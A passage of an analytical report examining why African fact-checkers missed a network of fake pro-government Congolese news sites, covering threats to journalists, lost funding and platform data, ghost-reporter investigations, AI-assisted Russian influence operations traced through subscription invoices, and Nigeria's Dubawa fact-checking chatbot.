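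| Asking a local reporter to look | Test a claim about a particular mine or battle |
| Following what goes viral | Very little, because hardly anyone shared the articles |

The weak point is choosing what to check by what goes viral, which would have given a team no reason to open an LKM site that it could have exposed in an afternoon.

Phoning to check a story also works less well when the story is about the government. In October, posts claimed that thousands of fighters from the Kamuina Nsapu militia had gathered in Kasaï-Central province to join the war against M23. Radio Okapi's *La réapparition de la milice Kamuina Nsapu* (2026) reported no sign of them on the ground and a formal denial by local authorities. Officials are a reasonable source on whether a militia has gathered in their territory, especially when evidence from the ground agrees. But the LKM articles typically supported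 the government. If a reporter had called a ministry about an article praising its mineral deal, the ministry would probably have confirmed the article.

The certification rules also favour checking single claims. In 2022, an organisation that wanted the IFCN's badge had to publish an average of at least one fact-check a week over six months, and at least three quarters of its checks had to concern matters that could affect people's welfare. These rules are a sensible way to keep out inactive organisations, but a small team that spent half a year investigating one network would have had to keep checking claims as well or lose its badge.

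Assigning two freelancers to investigate one network for three months would also have meant about 20 fewer fact-checks at Congo Check's 2022 rate.

### Threats and prosecution

Armed groups on both sides of the war threaten reporters. allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026), a July dispatch from the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), reported that many journalists had fled the east. Anne Nanduhura of Radio Tuungane, in the highlands of South Kivu, reported in June that government drones had killed two people and injured six. The next day, a man claiming to belong to the Wazalendo, militias allied with the government, phoned her and said she would be killed if she kept publishing. She received two more threats that month. Drones had bombed her station twice in March.

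Zachee Nabihazire Kalume, who directs Radio Faraja in the town of Sange, went into hiding in late June after a Wazalendo leader threatened to burn down the station. The leader complained in particular about a broadcast in which an army general ordered the militia to leave the town. The station had only broadcast an order from the government's own side, and the accuracy that fact-checkers can offer did not protect it.

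Conditions in rebel territory are not much better. In November the Committee to Protect Journalists called on the Front for the Refoundation of the Nation, the coalition that now includes M23, to stop censoring the station Kamole FM and ensure the safety of the journalist Guillaume Munguakonkwa (*New DRC rebel coalition threatens radio station, to vet broadcasts*, 2026).

A reporter in a government-held town who exposed pro-government propaganda could expect trouble from the same militias. In a rebel-held town the story might be welcome, but the reporter would risk looking like a rebel sympathiser and might find it hard to work in government-held areas again. None of the cases CPJ described involved research into fake websites, so this is a guess about how armed men would react, though it seems a fairly safe one given what they objected to in those cases.

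Journalists in Kinshasa are further from the fighting, but some have gone to prison. Stanis Bujakera Tshiamala, deputy director of the news site Actualite.cd and a correspondent for Reuters and Jeune Afrique, spent six months in jail on charges of forgery and spreading false information. He told the Columbia Journalism Review that he left prison in March 2024 and moved to the United States. He also said that when he tried to investigate child labour in the mines around Kolwezi, he was ordered to leave the province on the day he approached a site.

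Bujakera's case predates the LKM network and is weak evidence of how prosecutors would act in 2026. Still, the forgery charge matters to anyone investigating who paid for the articles, because the best proof would be a leaked contract or invoice. A Congolese editor would have to consider how a court might treat such a document before publishing it.

A journalist who has fled Bukavu can still investigate websites from Nairobi or Brussels by comparing bylines and domain records, and knows the region better than most foreign specialists. If somebody pays for the work, exile may be less of a handicap for this kind of investigation than for war reporting.

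### Money and data

Technology companies used to fund much of Africa's fact-checking. Google and Meta had sponsored earlier Africa Facts Summits, but in the second half of 2025 the International Fact-Checking Network wrote that they were "nowhere to be seen" at the summit in Dakar. The 162 participants came from 35 countries, and many paid for their own travel.

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users. It did not end the programme in Africa at the time, but an organisation that paid 24 people with money from the programme had reason to worry. Congo Check's trouble may have started earlier, because Meta requires its partners to hold a recognised certification and Congo Check's had expired a year before. It may have renewed the certification since.

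The United States also dismantled its aid agency, USAID, in 2025. USAID had been a major funder of independent media abroad, and Internews, which supported Balobaki's newsletter, had depended heavily on American money. It is unclear how much of the loss reached Congolese fact-checkers. Some projects still appear to have funding, since Studio Hirondelle was planning to expand its monitoring in 2026 and Radio Okapi had agreed to rebroadcast the studio's programmes weekly.

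Platform data has also become harder to get. X ended free bulk access for researchers in 2023. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool many newsrooms used to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook, and its replacement is open mainly to academic and non-profit researchers. Collections of free tools can disappear too. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found that the code-sharing site GitHub had recently restricted or banned at least half a dozen accounts or collections that shared links to resources for open-source investigations.

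Investigating a network of LKM's size without bulk data would have been inconvenient but still possible. At a minute per profile, a reporter could have noted the joining dates of 250 X accounts by hand in about four hours. Bulk data would have been much more useful at the start, for finding a group of accounts that kept sharing links to the same unknown newspapers. A newsroom without the data cannot run that kind of search, which requires no prior suspicion.

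### Ghost reporters in African news outlets

Investigators working on Africa have exposed operations at least as well hidden as LKM's. In the longest-running example, articles promoting Russian interests appeared under the names of invented journalists. In March 2025, Al Jazeera's *The ‘ghost reporters’ writing pro-Russian propaganda in West Africa* identified more than 15 of these writers, including one who had a dead man's identity. None had any trace of a real career, and together they had at least 200 articles to their names since early 2021.

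Al Jazeera worked with Philip Obaji, a journalist and a fellow at a research centre of the American University in Bulgaria. They followed document metadata, WhatsApp messages and payments, according to the university's *Africa’s Ghost Reporters* (2025). There were payments because a middleman was placing the articles in real newspapers. *Beyond Bots*, an analysis from Nigeria's Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development (CJID), explains that he offered finished texts to outlets short of money, which often published them with little checking.

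The same investigation is therefore evidence of both strong African reporting and weak checks at the outlets that ran the articles. Lack of money only partly explains the weak checks, since richer newsrooms have also published invented authors. In February 2026, OpenAI found that someone had used ChatGPT to write analyses under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin". One of South Africa's largest media groups had published them, and other African outlets and the news portal MSN had spread them further, according to Vanguard's *AI ‘expert’ exposed*. Code for Africa, a network of data journalists and technologists, verified the finding.

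Code for Africa then worked with Graphika on the August 2026 report about ghost reporters. The team started from a list of websites that Al Jazeera, France 24 and Code for Africa had already linked to such authors. It extended the list with open-source research and compared texts to find authors nobody had noticed, then had to decide whether each one was real.

The team identified 44 invented personas active between 2021 and 2026. Of these, 35 were ghost reporters credited as authors, and nine were fake experts quoted in other articles. The researchers were highly confident about 38 of the 44. Some of the other six shared a name with a real expert, and the team could not rule out that the real person had written the articles. The team was right to report this uncertainty, because a false accusation could end a real freelancer's career.

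Graphika counted 658 links, an average of fewer than three per website or Facebook account over more than five years. Some had many more, since the material clustered around 15 authors and 24 websites. But a typical editor in the sample would have seen only a few articles about security in the Sahel from a freelancer with a plausible biography.

The researchers worked in English and French and did not claim to have found everyone. Meta also supported them, though Graphika does not specify how. If that support included account data, they had information that a newspaper in Kinshasa could not get.

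### Two invoices for AI subscriptions

The investigation in the Central African Republic began when All Eyes on Wagner and its partner INPACT obtained two invoices from April and May 2026, one for ChatGPT and one for Claude, each for a little over €20. The billing address was a building in central Madrid with tourist apartments.

The invoices also contained two email addresses. The investigators searched for other accounts that used them and found one man, whom they identified as the local coordinator of Politology, a Russian influence organisation. They already knew the organisation well from a large leak of its internal documents, which the pan-African newspaper *The Continent* had obtained. In February 2026, a group of media outlets published the first findings from the leak and reported that Politology had come under the control of Russia's foreign intelligence service after the death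 of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary group.

The name on the ChatGPT invoice strengthened the connection. It belonged to a man who had been stationed at the French embassy in Bangui from October 2025 to January 2026. Media outlets linked to Politology had attacked him from March onwards, and those outlets appear in the budgets from the earlier leak. A random customer in Madrid is unlikely to have picked that name.

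The investigators knew who the customer was but could not see what anyone had done with the subscriptions, so they depended on OpenAI. The company could see what he had typed, and it traced the accounts and suspended them. Without the investigators, it would not have known who he was and would have had little reason to notice the activity, because summarising press reviews is such ordinary work.

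In the LKM case, no outsider has published an invoice, a contract or an employee's account. Any one of these might have shown who paid for the Congolese articles.

### What Dubawa's tools can do

Nigeria has some of the best-known African software for fact-checkers. In 2024, Dubawa, the verification arm of CJID, launched an AI tool, available on its website and WhatsApp, that answers questions about claims. According to Ismail's *Building AI That Knows Africa*, the developers first trained a model to distinguish factual claims from questions, concentrating on claims about health and politics. They then connected it to Dubawa's database of published fact-checks and revised it several times after journalists had tried it. A second tool extracts claims from audio recordings so that someone can check them.

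The WhatsApp version is aimed at messages in private groups, which DUBAWA points out are hard for outsiders to monitor. Users can forward a claim they have received, so the tool does not need access to the group.

Monsur Hussain, who led the chatbot's development, told Ismail that it had verified more than 6,000 claims and that people had used it in over 32 African countries. That is roughly 200 to 250 claims a month since the launch. The total is not directly comparable with Congo Check's 80 published articles, because answering a question from an existing database takes far less work than investigating something new. A researcher at CJID said that monitoring by hand had sometimes taken her days.

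These are measures of use, not accuracy. Hussain mentioned guardrails that keep the model on topic, but gave no error rate. *Fighting fake news with AI* (Ismail, 2026), a version of the article for the South African newspaper Daily Maverick, also presents the tool as helping people tell true information from false. Testing that would require a set of claims with known answers and a count of how many the chatbot got right, ideally by country and language. The Global Investigative Journalism Network has reported errors and difficulty with African accents in a similar tool, so performance could vary a good deal between, for example, English in Lagos and Lingala in Kinshasa.

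A fact-checking chatbot would probably not have recognised an LKM article, because few if any of the article's claims would have been in a database of earlier fact-checks.

The questions people send could be more useful than the answers. If 30 users asked about articles from the same unknown newspaper in one week, an editor would have a reason to look into it. This method would only work for sites with readers, but collecting the data would take little extra work because people already send the questions. Dubawa does not appear to have published an investigation based on this kind of pattern.

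### What the investigators had to work with

The ghost-reporter and Central African investigations all began with specific leads rather than a general search for propaganda. Graphika had a list of suspicious websites, All Eyes on Wagner had invoices, and OpenAI's own records led to "Dr Godsin". The teams then had time to follow the leads and partners who could supply what they lacked. A reporter in Kinshasa or Paris with two stories to file that day has few of these advantages.

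The Russian operations also involved many local people. Editors received offers, middlemen sent WhatsApp messages, and somebody paid for articles in real newspapers. A good African reporter can persuade such people to talk more easily than an analyst in New York can. The LKM operator published on its own sites. As far as is known, it needed nobody in Congo, pitched no Congolese editor and paid no station, so local reporters had nobody to interview. This isolation kept the network from finding an audience, but also protected it from the kind of journalism that African investigators do best.

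This makes the LKM network a poor test of African newsrooms in general. Finding its isolated websites, which had few readers and no local staff, was a narrow and rather unusual task. Brazilian and French journalists are not known to have found them either.

African countries also differ too much for one to represent the rest. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares Mali, where competing groups spread propaganda and few institutions filter it, with Ethiopia, where the state can organise much of the effort itself. An investigator in Mali has to sort out many small actors, while one in Ethiopia may have to accuse the government. The paper also points to gaps in the data available for African languages, which affect both the people who produce propaganda and those who try to detect it. A monitoring tool may therefore work well in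 one country and badly in another.

The operations also vary, and experience with forged letters would not help a newsroom much in tracing 70 websites to one server. Layan and Peruchon (2026) investigated a Russian network called "The Company", which produced fake letters and videos against an opposition party in Namibia and planned disinformation campaigns in Madagascar. In the Central African Republic, DFRLab found a group of inauthentic pages that spread false claims about elections, France and the UN peacekeeping mission.

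The successes also don't show that African investigators catch most operations, because people only know about the networks that somebody found. The published record would look the same whether investigators had exposed ten out of twelve or ten out of a thousand. Nobody knows how many networks have gone unnoticed in Europe and the United States either.

A fairer test would give reporters in several countries the address of one fake site and a week to find the others. Because everyone would start with the same lead, the results would depend much more on skill, tools and time. Editors could use the LKM sites for this, if Anthropic released the full list to whoever marked the answers.
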